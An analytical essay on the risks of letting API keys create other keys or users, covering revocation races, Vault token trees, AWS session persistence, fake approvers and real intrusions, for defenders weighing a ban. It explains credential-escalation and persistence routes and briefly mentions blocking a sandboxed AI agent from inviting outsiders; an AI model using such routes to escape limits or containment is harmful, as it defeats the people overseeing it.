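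The decidable case doesn't cover ordinary APIs, because a request to create a key usually adds the key and gives it scopes in one step. Harrison and colleagues themselves call systems that fit this case "not terribly realistic". According to *Decidability* (2014), a set of lecture slides on computer security, safety is also decidable if commands never delete or destroy anything and each tests only one condition. A subset rule doesn't fit this second case either, because the host must check both that the caller may create keys and that the caller has the scope it is passing on.

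### What the theorems mean for a real API

It can still be possible to know what a particular key can reach. Harrison and colleagues compare their result with a known fact about the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can prove that a particular language's grammar is not. Similarly, the argument above about parents and children proves that the script can't get beyond three scopes, provided that the host's subset rule has no exceptions and there is no other way to gain authority. Cloudflare's case can be settled just as quickly, but the answer is much less reassuring.

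The theorem rules out a universal checker, so platform designers have a reason to choose rules that are easy to analyse. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) studies one such set of rules, the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the rules and restates the main theorem.

The model is a diagram in which points represent subjects and objects, and arrows represent rights. A subject with the "take" right over another point can copy any right that point has. A subject with the "grant" right over another point can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new points, with any rights over them, and give up rights they have.

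A program can decide who might gain which right in time proportional to the size of the diagram, even though subjects can create as many points as they like. In a diagram that contains only subjects, one subject can gain a right if another already has it and a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, pointing in either direction, connects the two. Creating points doesn't complicate this test, because a new point starts out connected only to its creator and so can't join two separate groups.

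Rights can pass in both directions along an arrow when accounts can create other accounts. Suppose the administrator has "take" over deploy-bot, which lets her copy its rights but not give it any. Deploy-bot creates a new account and keeps both "take" and "grant" over it. The administrator copies the "grant" right over the new account from deploy-bot and uses it to give that account "read database". Deploy-bot then takes "read database" from the new account.

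This works only if the administrator helps, which a thief with a stolen key can't expect. Snyder therefore also defines theft, in which no one who starts with the right gives it away. He proves that a subject can steal a right only if it can gain the "take" right over someone who has the right it wants to steal.

On AWS, permission to create keys for another user amounts to a "take" right over that user, and permission to rewrite a function's code amounts to the same right over the function's role. The attacker in the Sysdig case used two such permissions to move from the compromised user to the function's role, and then to the user "frick".

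Snyder's definition of theft is still rather pessimistic about a stolen key, because it assumes the thief can trick every other user into helping. A thief working alone can only follow "take" arrows outwards from the key. The administrator can therefore estimate the authority within the thief's reach by drawing an arrow from one principal to another wherever the first can obtain the second's credentials or change the code the second runs. She then follows the arrows from the script's key and adds up what all the principals along the way may do. A computer could do this quickly for thousands of principals.

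The method needs adjusting for real platforms. The original rules let "take" copy any right, so they can't express an exception like Cloudflare's ban on child tokens that can manage other tokens. Permissions to edit policies need their own arrows, because someone who can use them can change the other arrows in the diagram. *PRACTICAL TAKE-GRANT SYSTEMS*, a doctoral thesis that applied the model to an existing computer system, concluded that the model can be used to find security flaws if it is suitably extended.

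It is harder to find all the ways a credential can lead to greater authority. Rhino Security Labs offers a scanner that checks every user in an AWS account for the routes in its catalogue, which built on earlier research by the security firm CyberArk. A clean result means that the scanner found none of the routes it knows about. In the Sysdig case, an analysis that left out the permission to rewrite a function's code would have found no path from the stolen credentials to "frick".

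## What issuing credentials does when authority stays the same

Suppose the calendar company's host adopts the subset rule without exceptions, and nobody can gain authority in any other way. The deployment script's key now has four scopes: "deploy", "read logs", "create keys" and "write storage". It has the last one only so that the script can pass it on to the hairdressing chains' keys. Neither the script nor a thief who copies its key can use any scope outside those four.

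The administrator also relies on controls other than scopes. She can revoke the key, set an expiry date, limit the addresses it works from or the number of requests it can make, and check the host's records to see how it was used. Each control applies to one key, so a thief who creates a second key with the same scopes may escape all of them.

### The revocation race

A thief copies the script's key at nine o'clock and starts creating one new key a minute. The developers notice immediately, but they find and revoke only one of the thief's keys every ten minutes, because the script also creates keys for the chains and they have to check each time that they aren't cutting off a customer. By ten o'clock, the thief has had 61 keys, including the copied one. The developers have revoked six, and 55 still work.

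After t minutes, the number of working keys is 1 + t − t/10, or 1 + 0.9t. The number keeps growing unless the developers revoke keys faster than the thief creates them. Revoking the copied key first doesn't help, because any key created from it can create the next one.

A host can slow the thief down without recording which key created which. If children can't create keys, as at Cloudflare, revoking the copied key at ten past nine leaves the thief with ten children and no way to make more. The developers then need another 100 minutes to revoke those ten. A cap on the number of keys would also limit the total, but each revocation would make room for a replacement.

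If revoking a key also revokes its descendants, the developers could wait until ten o'clock and still end all 61 keys at once by revoking the copied one. They would have to pick the right key, since revoking a child ends only that child and its descendants. They would also cut off the forty chains, whose keys descend from the script's key as well. Disabling deploy-bot would end the same keys without requiring a record of which key created which, but it would also end any others the administrator had made for deploy-bot by hand.

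Revocation also takes time to reach all of a platform's servers. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials of deleting a key and then sending several requests a second with it. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, and for nearly 23 in the slowest trial. Leon does not say that these keys could create others, but a key with that ability would have had time to create 16 more after its deletion. Even a host that revoked a deleted key's descendants would have to wait for the deletion to reach every server. Google can revoke keys faster, since its service-account keys stopped working after about five seconds.

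A few seconds can be enough for an automated attack. Leon mentions that for four seconds after deletion, AWS keys could still create new credentials. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* reports that AWS has since stopped a deactivated key from creating another key, but that a fast program with administrator access could still undo most attempts to shut it out. The dependable remedy in Sonrai's tests was a rule denying access that was set for the whole organisation, above the account the intruder controlled. Sonrai sells a product that relies on such rules.

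### Expiry, addresses and allowances

If a key that expires after 24 hours can be used to create other keys, a thief can create a successor in its last minute and repeat this once a day to keep access indefinitely. The host can prevent this by making every new key expire no later than the key that created it, so that all of them expire within 24 hours of the first key's creation.

The thief could also escape an address limit by creating a child credential without one. Copying the parent's list of allowed addresses to the child fixes this, as long as the caller can shorten the list but not add to it.

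Copying does not work for a limit on the number of uses. Suppose a key can make ten requests, and creating a key counts as one of them. If each child starts with ten requests of its own, the thief never runs out of requests. Giving the child only as many requests as its parent has left also fails, because after the first request there are two keys with nine requests each. If each of those creates a child, there are four keys with eight. After nine rounds the thief has 2⁹ = 512 keys with one request each, and can use all 512 requests for something other than creating keys. To keep the limit at ten, the host must keep a single count for the whole family of keys.

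Rate limits, which cap how many requests a key can make in a given time, have the same weakness. If each key can make 100 requests a minute, the thief's 55 keys can make 5,500, even though each child key has the same limit as its parent. Anthropic avoids this by setting rate limits for each workspace and for the whole organisation, so a second key in the same workspace doesn't increase the number of requests allowed.

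### Tracing an act to a key

The administrator has made one key for the build server and another for a developer's laptop. Both act as deploy-bot, but the host's records show which key made each request. A thief copies the laptop's key, uses it to create a new key, and deploys a broken site with the new one. The records correctly attribute the deployment to deploy-bot, but they list a key that nobody at the company recognises. An investigator has to trace that key back to the laptop's key. If the thief had made a chain of ten keys, each created with the one before, and deployed the site with the last, the investigator would have to follow ten log entries.

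The child could instead inherit a label that the caller can't change. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes such a label for role sessions, called the source identity. Once set, it stays the same even if the session takes on another role, whereas the session's name can change at each step. The label also helps with revocation, because an administrator can block every session that has a particular source identity.

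*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for swapping one token for another, defines a field that can list the parties through which authority has passed. Each service decides whether to issue tokens that contain this field. If a service instead issues a token that lets one principal impersonate another, whoever receives it can't tell the two apart.

Deleting a key can also make tracing harder. Leon found that Google's usage graph groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under the single label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so an investigator can't tell from the graph whether a thief is still trying a stolen key or an old program hasn't been updated.

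### Vault's token tree

HashiCorp's Vault stores a company's passwords and other secrets and gives them to programs that present a token. It tracks derived credentials more completely than the other platforms discussed here. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, Vault records which token created each new one, and the new token can have all or only some of its parent's policies. A token's properties can't change after it is created, except for its count of remaining uses, which falls with each request.

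HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that when Vault revokes a token, it also revokes the token's children, their children, and so on. It also cancels their leases, including any temporary passwords it created for them in other systems, such as databases. HashiCorp's reason is that a user should not be able to "escape revocation by simply generating a never-ending tree of child tokens". The same thing happens when a parent token expires, so a child can't outlast its parent.

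This would be a problem for the hairdressing chains, whose calendars would stop working whenever the script's token expired. Vault therefore also has "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so survive the token that created them. HashiCorp's *token create* says that creating an orphan with this command requires "sudo", an extra level of permission. Administrators can also allow it in other ways, such as through a preset role. The restriction makes sense because a thief who could create orphans could keep access after the stolen token was revoked, which the tree is meant to prevent.

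A separate operation revokes one token and turns its immediate children into orphans. HashiCorp advises caution with it. If a developer used it on a stolen token by mistake, all the thief's other tokens would keep working.

Tokens that people or programs get by logging in have no parent either. Vault records which login method produced them, so if an intruder takes over the company's GitHub organisation, the administrator can revoke every token that came from a GitHub login. This also cuts off legitimate users, but they can log in again once the company has dealt with the intruder.

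Batch tokens are one of two kinds of Vault token that can't create children. They are encrypted and carry the information Vault needs to check them, so Vault doesn't store a record of each one. HashiCorp doesn't say why they can't have children, but it's probably because there is no stored record to attach a child to. Nobody can revoke a batch token individually, but it stops working if its parent does.

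Large companies can run several linked copies of Vault. A batch token works across them only if it is an orphan, because the other copies cannot check whether a parent is still valid. A company that wants its batch tokens to work on all of its copies therefore cannot end them through a parent.

The other kind is the limited-use token, which stops working after a set number of requests. If it could create ordinary child tokens, a token good for one request could use that request to create a child with no limit, and so get around its own. Vault prevents this by barring limited-use tokens from creating children, which is simpler than making a token and all its descendants share one count.

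The ban can also lead people to remove a token's use limit. In the HashiCorp forum thread *restricted use token cannot generate child tokens*, TomHowarth describes connecting Vault to Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other cloud services. He had followed an example in the documentation that limited the token to ten uses, but Terraform failed because it needed to create a child token. The reply explained that child tokens might escape the limit and advised him to set it to zero. That allowed unlimited uses, and he could then run Terraform.

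### Sessions that outlive their key

Many platforms let people derive one credential from another in such a way that disabling the first does not disable the second. AWS is the best documented case. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a stolen long-lived key to obtain a temporary session through GetFederationToken. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that a group called JavaGhost did the same. The session kept working after the victims disabled the stolen key, and AWS allows such sessions to last up to 36 hours.

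CrowdStrike says that many companies only disable the key and leave the user's account in place, partly because they train their staff to preserve evidence. With the right permissions, an intruder could use the surviving session to re-enable the key through the AWS website, where the limit on managing identities doesn't apply. The log entry for this change includes the user behind the session but not the key that created the session.

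AWS checks the user's current permissions at every request, so although the session doesn't end when its key does, it loses any permission that the user loses. CrowdStrike therefore recommends attaching a deny-all policy to the user, which stops the session and keeps the account intact for investigators. Kruse's *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an old post on AWS's security blog, says that deleting the user also works.

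Kruse also describes a policy that denies only sessions created before a chosen time. This partly replaces a token tree, because one change ends every earlier session without anyone having to know where each came from. AWS revokes sessions under a role in the same way. But sessions that start after the chosen time still work, so the company has to disable the stolen key first, or the thief can use it to request a new session.

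None of these policies works on sessions that belong to an account's root user, the identity with complete control over the account. AWS's *Account Manipulation* says that nobody can revoke these sessions during their one-hour lifetime. According to CrowdStrike, an organisation-wide denial can contain them if the account is part of an organisation. AWS advises against creating root user sessions.

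The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens leaves a similar gap. Jones and colleagues call the exchange "a one-time event" that does not closely tie the new token to the old one. A service may pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it. It also allows for a client that needs access after the original credential has stopped working.

Thales, which sells identity software, adds the missing connection in its own product. Its *OAuth Token Exchange* says that revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it, and that an exchanged token can't outlast the original. But if a program obtained a token with its own credentials rather than on behalf of a user, revoking that token doesn't affect the tokens derived from it. Unattended programs like the deployment script therefore lack this protection.

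### Keys that outlive their creator or their parent's authority

When a developer leaves the calendar company and the administrator closes his account, his Anthropic keys may still work, depending on their type. Anthropic's *Authentication* says that a personal key acts as the user it belongs to and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account's key stops working when someone archives the service account, whoever created the key. A workspace key, which is an older type, doesn't act as anyone and keeps working until it expires or someone disables it, deletes it or archives its workspace.

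Anthropic recommends the first two types so that keys "don't accidentally outlive the people or workloads that own them". But the owner of a key may not be the person who created it. If the developer made a key for a service account and kept a copy, the copy still works after he leaves. Service account keys keep working so that a company's website doesn't go down when an employee resigns. But the administrator then has to replace every shared key he could have copied, and she can't find out which ones those are by closing his account.

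A child can also keep authority that its parent has lost. Suppose deploy-bot's key has "read database" for one week while the company moves its data, and the key creates a child with the same scope. The host checks the subset rule at creation, and the child passes. The next week the administrator removes "read database" from the parent. If the host doesn't check again, the child can still read customers' phone numbers. To prevent this, the host must either enforce the subset rule at every request or remove the scope from the parent's descendants when it is removed from the parent.

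In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, a user can receive a privilege along with the right to pass it on. According to the manual page published by Crunchy Data, a firm that supports PostgreSQL, an administrator who tries to revoke the privilege after the user has passed it on gets an error. Adding the word CASCADE revokes it from the later recipients as well. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* notes that before version 16, the program did not record who had passed on membership in a role, so CASCADE had no effect on memberships.

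### What a full tree removes

The subset rule limits what each key can do, but not how many keys exist or how long they last. A tree like Vault's ends the revocation race and deals with expiry, but some of the other harms need separate rules.

| Control on the parent | Subset rule alone | With a full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Children keep working | Children end with the parent |
| Expiry | A child can last longer | Children end with the parent |
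| Use count | Children add more uses | Still needs a shared count or a ban on children |
| Address limit | A child may work from anywhere | Still needs the host to copy the limit |
| Rate limit per key | Each child adds to the allowance | Still needs a shared limit |
| Record of which key acted | May show only the child | Leads back to the first key in the tree |
| Removal of one scope | A child may keep it | Still needs a check at each request, unless the administrator revokes the parent |

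The right-hand column assumes that the thief can't create orphans. It also assumes that the thief can't log in as anyone, since a token from a new login starts its own tree. If the thief could use the stolen key to create a user account and then log in to it, revoking the key and all its descendants would leave that account untouched.

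## Why creating users is a separate danger

Suppose the administrator also gives the script's key the "create users" scope so that the script can set up a login at the host for a technician at each hairdressing chain. A thief who copies the key creates a user called "k.meyer", chooses its password and registers his own phone as the second factor. He can still log in as k.meyer after the developers revoke the script's key.

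Another key for deploy-bot would still act as deploy-bot, but k.meyer is a new principal. It has no history, so the host has no normal activity to compare with a login at three in the morning. The count toward any per-user limit, such as a maximum number of keys, starts again from zero. An investigator who searches the records for deploy-bot will find that it created k.meyer, but needs another search to see what k.meyer did next.

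The thief can also use k.meyer to do things that platforms reserve for people. On a platform like Braintrust, people can create keys but API keys can't. If an API key could create a user, its holder could log in as that user and create more keys. Multi-factor login wouldn't prevent this, because the thief would register his own phone. It checks that the person logging in is the one who set up the account, not that the company hired him.

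### Creating, inviting, promoting and resetting

Platforms often group several operations under "manage users", and they carry different risks.

| Operation | Effect on the list of users | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a user | Adds one, with a login that the caller chooses | Whatever a new user may do |
| Inviting a user | Adds one when someone accepts | The same, if he can read mail sent to the invited address |
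| Assigning a role | None | More authority for a user he already controls |
| Resetting a login | None | Whatever an existing user may do |

Requiring people to accept an invitation by email doesn't stop a thief who can send the invitation to himself. According to Anthropic's *Create Invite*, a program that invites someone to a company's account supplies the email address and role, so a thief could give his own address unless the company restricts which addresses can join. If the company pays for a fixed number of seats and they are all taken, Anthropic rejects the invitation instead of selling another seat, which provides some accidental protection.

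A host could let the script create users without roles and leave the roles to the administrator. K.meyer could then log in but do little. This works only if the script can't also change who belongs to which group. Rhino Security Labs points out that on AWS, someone with permission to add users to groups can add themselves to an existing group and gain its permissions.

Setting an existing user's password doesn't create a user, so a ban on creating users wouldn't cover it. AWS has two permissions that allow this. One lets its holder change another user's password for the AWS website. The other lets its holder create a "login profile", which is a first password for a user who has none. Either way, the holder gains all of that user's permissions.

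If a thief changes someone's password, the owner will probably notice because the old one stops working. Creating a first password is easier to miss, because a user set up for a program typically has only keys and nobody tries to log in with a password. The thief can then log in to the website as a user that the company thinks of as a program.

A second factor on the victim's account can still keep the thief out after a password reset. PropelAuth, which sells login systems to software firms, offers separate API key permissions for updating users' passwords and for managing their multi-factor settings. Someone who steals a key with both permissions can probably take over an account.

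### Reusing a deleted user's name

A user created without roles may still have some. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that an attacker who creates a user with the same name as a deleted one can inherit all the deleted user's rights. This is possible because the bindings that attach roles to users identify each user by name and can remain after the user is deleted.

Suppose the calendar company's host works the same way. Tom, a developer, left last year. The administrator deleted his account but forgot to remove a binding that let "tom" read the customer database. A thief who can create users but can't assign roles can read customers' phone numbers by naming his new user "tom" instead of "k.meyer". The host's records will show the same name for both.

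Kubernetes advises administrators to review permissions regularly and look for redundant entries. A platform can avoid the problem altogether by giving each user an internal number that it never reuses and attaching permissions to that number.

### Rules that count approvals

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. At the calendar company, the host puts a change on the live site only after two developers have approved it, so a careless or dishonest developer can't change the site without a colleague's agreement.

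The company wants at least two people to approve a change, but the host can check only that at least two accounts did. The two conditions give the same answer as long as each approving account belongs to a different person. Anyone who can create accounts can make that false by controlling more than one of the approving accounts.

To get a harmful change onto the site, the thief uses the script's key to create two users with the developer role, then logs in as each and approves the change. The host counts two approvals, although nobody at the company has read the change. A dishonest developer would need only one extra account, because he already has his own vote. Requiring more approvals makes little difference. If the company raises the number from two to five, the thief can create the three extra accounts in a few seconds, while three more people have to review every honest change.

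New keys alone don't give a thief more votes, since fifty keys for deploy-bot still belong to one principal. A key or password for somebody else's account would let him use that person's vote, but he could never collect more votes than the company has approvers.

Microsoft's Intune, a service for managing a company's laptops and phones, has a rule of this kind. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* says "a second administrative account" must approve a protected change, and the approver must belong to a chosen group. The rule drew attention after an attack on the medical technology firm Stryker on 11 March 2026. A week later, CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to strengthen systems like Intune. Its advice included requiring several administrators to approve high-impact actions, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint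 Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026).

McMurry (2026), on a security vendor's blog, calls this "a speed bump, not a wall". He argues that an intruder with Global Administrator rights, the highest level in Microsoft's login service, can create another account, make it an approver and approve their own request within minutes. This is an argument rather than a test result, but what little is known about Stryker fits it. A BleepingComputer report, copied by Fixed Intel, cites one unnamed source who said the intruders took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. If that is right, they already had the two accounts that Intune's rule requires and would only have needed to add one of them to the approval group.

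petervanderwoude.nl's *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* explains that Microsoft now requires another administrator's approval for changes to the approval policy itself, which makes the rule harder to switch off. But an intruder who can add an account to the approval group doesn't need to change the policy.

Some companies add artificial approvers on purpose. Renovate is a program that proposes updates to the outside software a project depends on, and it can merge its own proposals once they pass the project's tests. If a project requires reviews, Renovate has to wait for one, so it offers two helper apps for GitHub that approve its proposals automatically. The code for one of them describes it as an app that Renovate users install "only to submit approving" reviews.

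These companies know what they have installed, and they may be right that routine updates don't need human review. But anyone who later checks the records will see an approval for a change that no person reviewed. GitHub also lets a project exempt Renovate from the review rule, which has the same practical result and leaves a more accurate record.

### Which repairs help

The calendar company could accept approvals only from accounts on a fixed list. The thief could still create k.meyer, but k.meyer's approval wouldn't count. Code-owner files, which name the people who must review particular parts of a project, work in a similar way, and Renovate's manual notes that they can block automatic merging. Any change to the list should need approval from people already on it, or the thief might add k.meyer. The list should also identify people by something other than a reusable name. Otherwise,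 if Tom's old entry were still there, the thief could create an account under his name and use it to approve changes.

Verifying people addresses the false assumption directly, by having someone check that each approving account belongs to a different employee. The host then ignores approvals from all other accounts. An email address or phone number isn't enough, because one person can have several. A large company would need its personnel department to do the checking, and contractors would be hard to include. For six people who share an office, the administrator can do it by writing the fixed list herself.

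A waiting period, such as a week before a new account can approve anything, is weaker. It would hinder an attacker who works in minutes, like the one in the Sysdig case. But a patient attacker can create the account and wait, so the delay helps against them only if someone checks the new users in the meantime.

A thief can still get around all of these fixes by resetting the login of a listed, verified and long-established approver. To guard against this, the host should also suspend an account's right to approve for some time after a reset.

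Another idea is to count an account and its creator as one approver. But the administrator created all six accounts at the calendar company, so this would leave the company with a single approver. The idea works better if it applies only to users that programs created. A ban on programs creating users is simpler and stops a thief who has only the script's key, but it doesn't stop a dishonest administrator from logging in and creating as many users as she likes.

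### Each ban needs the other

A ban on creating keys protects less if the same credential can add users who may create them. Anthropic's Admin API keys can't create API keys, but they can invite developers, who can. A thief with a stolen Admin API key could therefore invite himself as a developer, accept the invitation, and create an API key. This is an inference from Anthropic's manuals, not a reported incident.

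A thief who holds an Admin API key already has a lot of power and may not gain much more, but an ordinary API key would probably also let the thief run Anthropic's models at the company's expense. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* says that customers can't choose scopes for an Admin key in the Console, and that each one gives full access to every operation that accepts it. The holder can already remove ordinary members and deactivate keys, but the operations listed there are for management and reporting, not for using the models.

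He might not even need the developer role. When a member signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic automatically creates an API key for them. *Claude Console Roles and Permissions* describes a role for people who only use Claude Code and doesn't list managing API keys among its powers. So inviting someone to that role can still lead to a new key, although Anthropic disables the key when the company removes the member.

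Anthropic limits this route. Programs can't assign the administrator's role through the API, and only administrators can create Admin API keys, so the thief can't use one Admin API key to get another this way. In a trial version for enterprise customers, Anthropic also stops programs from adding anyone to a group that grants an owner's access, whether directly or by invitation. It rejects invitations sent from a Claude sandbox, a closed environment for running code, if the sandbox has restricted network access, probably to stop an agent confined there from letting someone else into the organization.

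OpenAI divides the powers differently in the trial system for its coding agent. A program that creates a credential for software must name an existing person or service account. It can't create a new one this way, so it can't add a false approver. But unless OpenAI limits which accounts the program can name, someone who steals the program's credential could choose an account with more authority. So a system that bans programs from creating users should also limit which existing accounts they can create credentials for.

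The dangers described here come from users who join the account that the credential belongs to. PropelAuth offers "Create Users" as a scope for API keys and suggests giving it to AI agents that sign up new customers, but those are users of the product that PropelAuth's customer is selling. In the calendar company's case, they would be hairdressers who want to take bookings, and a hairdresser's account can't approve a deployment or create a key at the host. PropelAuth says that a scoped key limits the damage a misled agent can do. That is reasonable for a key that creates accounts for hairdressers, as long as new users can't do much in the product.

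### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate systems. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) says they began by guessing the password of an old test account with no multi-factor login. The account was in a separate tenant, Microsoft's word for one organisation's area of its login service.

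From there, the intruders took over an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate tenant. They created more applications, and a new user account to consent to those applications in the corporate tenant. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes, and targeted employees' email.

In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) reconstructed the permissions these steps would have required. Creating the user required a high privilege, which he thinks the intruders had through the old application. But the new user needed no special privilege to consent, as long as the applications requested only permissions that didn't need an administrator's approval. Each consent created a service principal for the application in the corporate tenant. The intruders could then act as that principal using credentials they kept in another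 tenant.

A ban on applications creating users would have removed one of these steps, but it probably wouldn't have protected the email. Robbins believes the old application could grant any application role, even to itself. If so, the intruders could have given it access to the mailboxes without a new user or new applications. The extra applications gave them more ways back in. Microsoft notes that attackers can use such applications to hide their activity and keep access after losing the account they first took over.

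## Is a permanent ban justified?

The calendar company's administrator still wants her script to create forty storage keys. If the host refuses, it overrules a customer who may have taken every precaution. A permanent ban on creating credentials or users with automated credentials therefore needs an argument that holds for careful customers too. The argument has five premises:

1. The power to create credentials or users can undo the limits on the key that holds it.
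2. Automated credentials leak, or someone misuses them, often enough that a platform should plan for it.
3. Administrators grant more access than programs need and rarely take it back, so leaving the choice to them fails.
4. Customers can meet their legitimate needs in other ways.
5. The ban costs less than the harm it prevents.

The conclusion depends directly on the last premise, and the other four mainly support that premise. Someone could agree that keys leak and administrators are careless but still reject the ban as too burdensome.

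### Whether issuing undoes a key's limits

A key that can create other keys with any scope, as at Cloudflare, can escape its own limits, and so can a key that can create a user and log in as that user. The best objection to a permanent ban is that the platform's rules are at fault, rather than the ability to issue keys. If a new key can't exceed its parent's permissions and stops working when its parent does, as in Vault's token tree, creating one undoes few of the parent's limits. Creating users therefore lets a key escape its limits almost everywhere, but creating keys does so only on some platforms.

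Other scopes can undo limits too. If the calendar's website has its own credential for the customer database, a thief with the "deploy" scope could put up a version of the site that sends him the phone numbers. No host would ban automated deployment for that reason, because deploying is the script's whole job. But the developers can end a bad deployment by restoring the old version, while a key the thief created would still work afterwards. The case for singling out issuing depends on how much longer the thief keeps his access.

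### How often automated credentials leak

GitGuardian counted 34% more new secrets in public code in 2025 than in 2024. The administrator can't use that increase to estimate how likely her own key is to leak, because nobody knows how many secrets exist in total.

In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious code hidden in shared JavaScript packages searched for credentials on every machine that installed the packages. GitGuardian examined the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. A working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have achieved little. Build servers, where the calendar company keeps its script's key, made up 59% of the machines.

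Thieves had already broken into every machine in that sample, so the sample doesn't give a rate either, but the premise doesn't need one. Suppose a platform's customers have 100,000 keys that can create other keys, and one in a thousand leaks each year. Each customer might reasonably ignore such a small risk, but the platform would face a hundred thefts a year and has to decide in advance what those thieves can do.

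### AWS's quarantine for exposed keys

AWS already uses this kind of ban when it knows that a user's credentials have been exposed or stolen. It can attach a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 to the user (AWS, 2024), which stops them from creating access keys, users and first passwords, and from obtaining temporary sessions through GetSessionToken or GetFederationToken. The policy also blocks attaching permissions, rewriting a function's code, starting servers and running AI models. The first version (AWS, 2020) already blocked the creation of keys and users.

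The policy's stated aim is to limit fraud that runs up unauthorised charges, without affecting what the customer already has running. Like any list of blocked actions, the policy has gaps. The key still works for anything not listed, such as taking on a role.

The quarantine is good evidence that a large platform considers issuing too dangerous to leave with a stolen key. But it also suggests an objection to a permanent ban, because AWS lets customers grant these privileges and removes them only when something has gone wrong. If removing them then worked reliably, careful customers could keep the privileges.

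AWS can quarantine a key only after it learns of the leak. The attacker in the Sysdig case created an administrator's key eight minutes after stealing the first credentials. A key copied from a private build server may never appear anywhere that AWS could notice it. A permanent ban is already in force before the leak, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the theft.

### Whether administrators grant too much

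In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose that an AI agent start with little authority and temporarily receive more when a task needs it. To show that least privilege is rare in practice, they cite one vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that classified 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows as over-privileged. They quote both figures correctly, but neither is quite the evidence needed to argue for the ban.

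The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments across the main cloud platforms. This measure can make even wide use look small. The platforms have over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would be using only 1%. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days, which suggests that many were abandoned. For identities that represent software, Microsoft says only that they used less than 5% of their permissions.

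Some of Microsoft's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that software identities outnumber people ten to one, and that over half of all identities are "super admins" with access to everything. People would then be only an eleventh of all identities, so even if every person were a super admin, at least four-fifths of super admins would be software. Microsoft puts that share at "over 40%". It may have averaged some figures across customers instead of pooling them. Microsoft also ends the report by inviting readers to try its product for finding unused permissions. The report's general message is believable, but the exact number deserves little weight.

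The 99.8% comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub's build machines run when, for example, a developer changes the code. GitHub gives each run a temporary token, which at that time could write to the code repository by default. A developer could limit the token's access by adding a "permissions" field to the file, but only 900 of the 447,238 workflows had one. Koishybayev and colleagues counted the rest as over-privileged.

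However, GitHub (2021) announced these controls only in April 2021, and the researchers' list of repositories runs to July. They also found the repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's own bot account, which left out repositories whose workflows never changed anything. The sample therefore favours projects where at least one workflow may have needed write access. The figure shows that very few developers had changed a new setting after three months, which isn't evidence that they had considered the matter and granted too much.

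Later evidence suggests that people do change such settings, but slowly. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the 2022 and 2024 versions of the same 18,938 workflows, all from popular and active projects. The share with no permissions field fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Meanwhile, GitHub made read-only tokens the default, but only for new organisations and repositories (GitHub, 2023). Four months later, GitHub (2023) said that a significant number of workflows still had write access they didn't need because of their default settings.

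This evidence supports a safe default better than it supports a ban. If most people leave settings alone, a "create keys" scope that starts switched off will usually stay off. But an administrator in a hurry could pick "All" and grant the scope without noticing. A platform can prevent that by leaving the scope out of "All", so that administrators have to select it by name.

A large company can also take the choice away from most of its administrators. Sample controls from AWS block everyone except a short list of administrative principals from creating keys and users, and the company's security team decides who is on the list. This would add little at the calendar company, where the person who wanted an exception would also write the list.

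The claim that administrators rarely take access back has firmer support. Microsoft found that more than 45% of organisations had AWS access keys that nobody had replaced for at least six months. Of the problems that GitGuardian's product for managing such credentials flagged for its customers, 60.4% were secrets that should already have expired or been replaced. A safe default doesn't help when an administrator deliberately grants access and then forgets about it. But a platform could make the scope itself expire after, say, 30 days unless she renews it. That would deal with forgetfulness and restrict administrators less than a permanent ban.

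### Other ways to meet the need

**Self-rotation** is the narrowest substitute. GitLab's `self_rotate` scope lets a script replace its own token before the token expires, but not any other token.

Self-rotation lets a token replace itself without letting it create additional tokens. A thief can still rotate a stolen token, but the script that relied on it would then fail at its next deployment, giving the developers a reason to investigate. If the thief could create a second token instead, the first would keep working and nobody might notice.

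**Workload identity federation** removes the stored key, so a thief has no key to copy from the build server between jobs. Each time a job starts, the build service signs a statement of where the job comes from, and the host exchanges it for a short-lived token for deploy-bot.

The power to obtain credentials has moved, though. The build service now confirms the identity of each program that requests a credential, and whoever can edit the federation rules decides what each program gets. A developer who can change the job's code can also obtain deploy-bot's token.

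Federation also doesn't create the principals it issues tokens for. If each chain's copy of the calendar needs its own service account, someone still has to create forty of them. At Anthropic, a program needs an "org:admin" token to do this, and that token covers the whole organisation even if the federation rule behind it belongs to a single workspace. A customer who automates this task must therefore grant far more authority than it needs. A scope limited to creating service accounts in one workspace would be safer.

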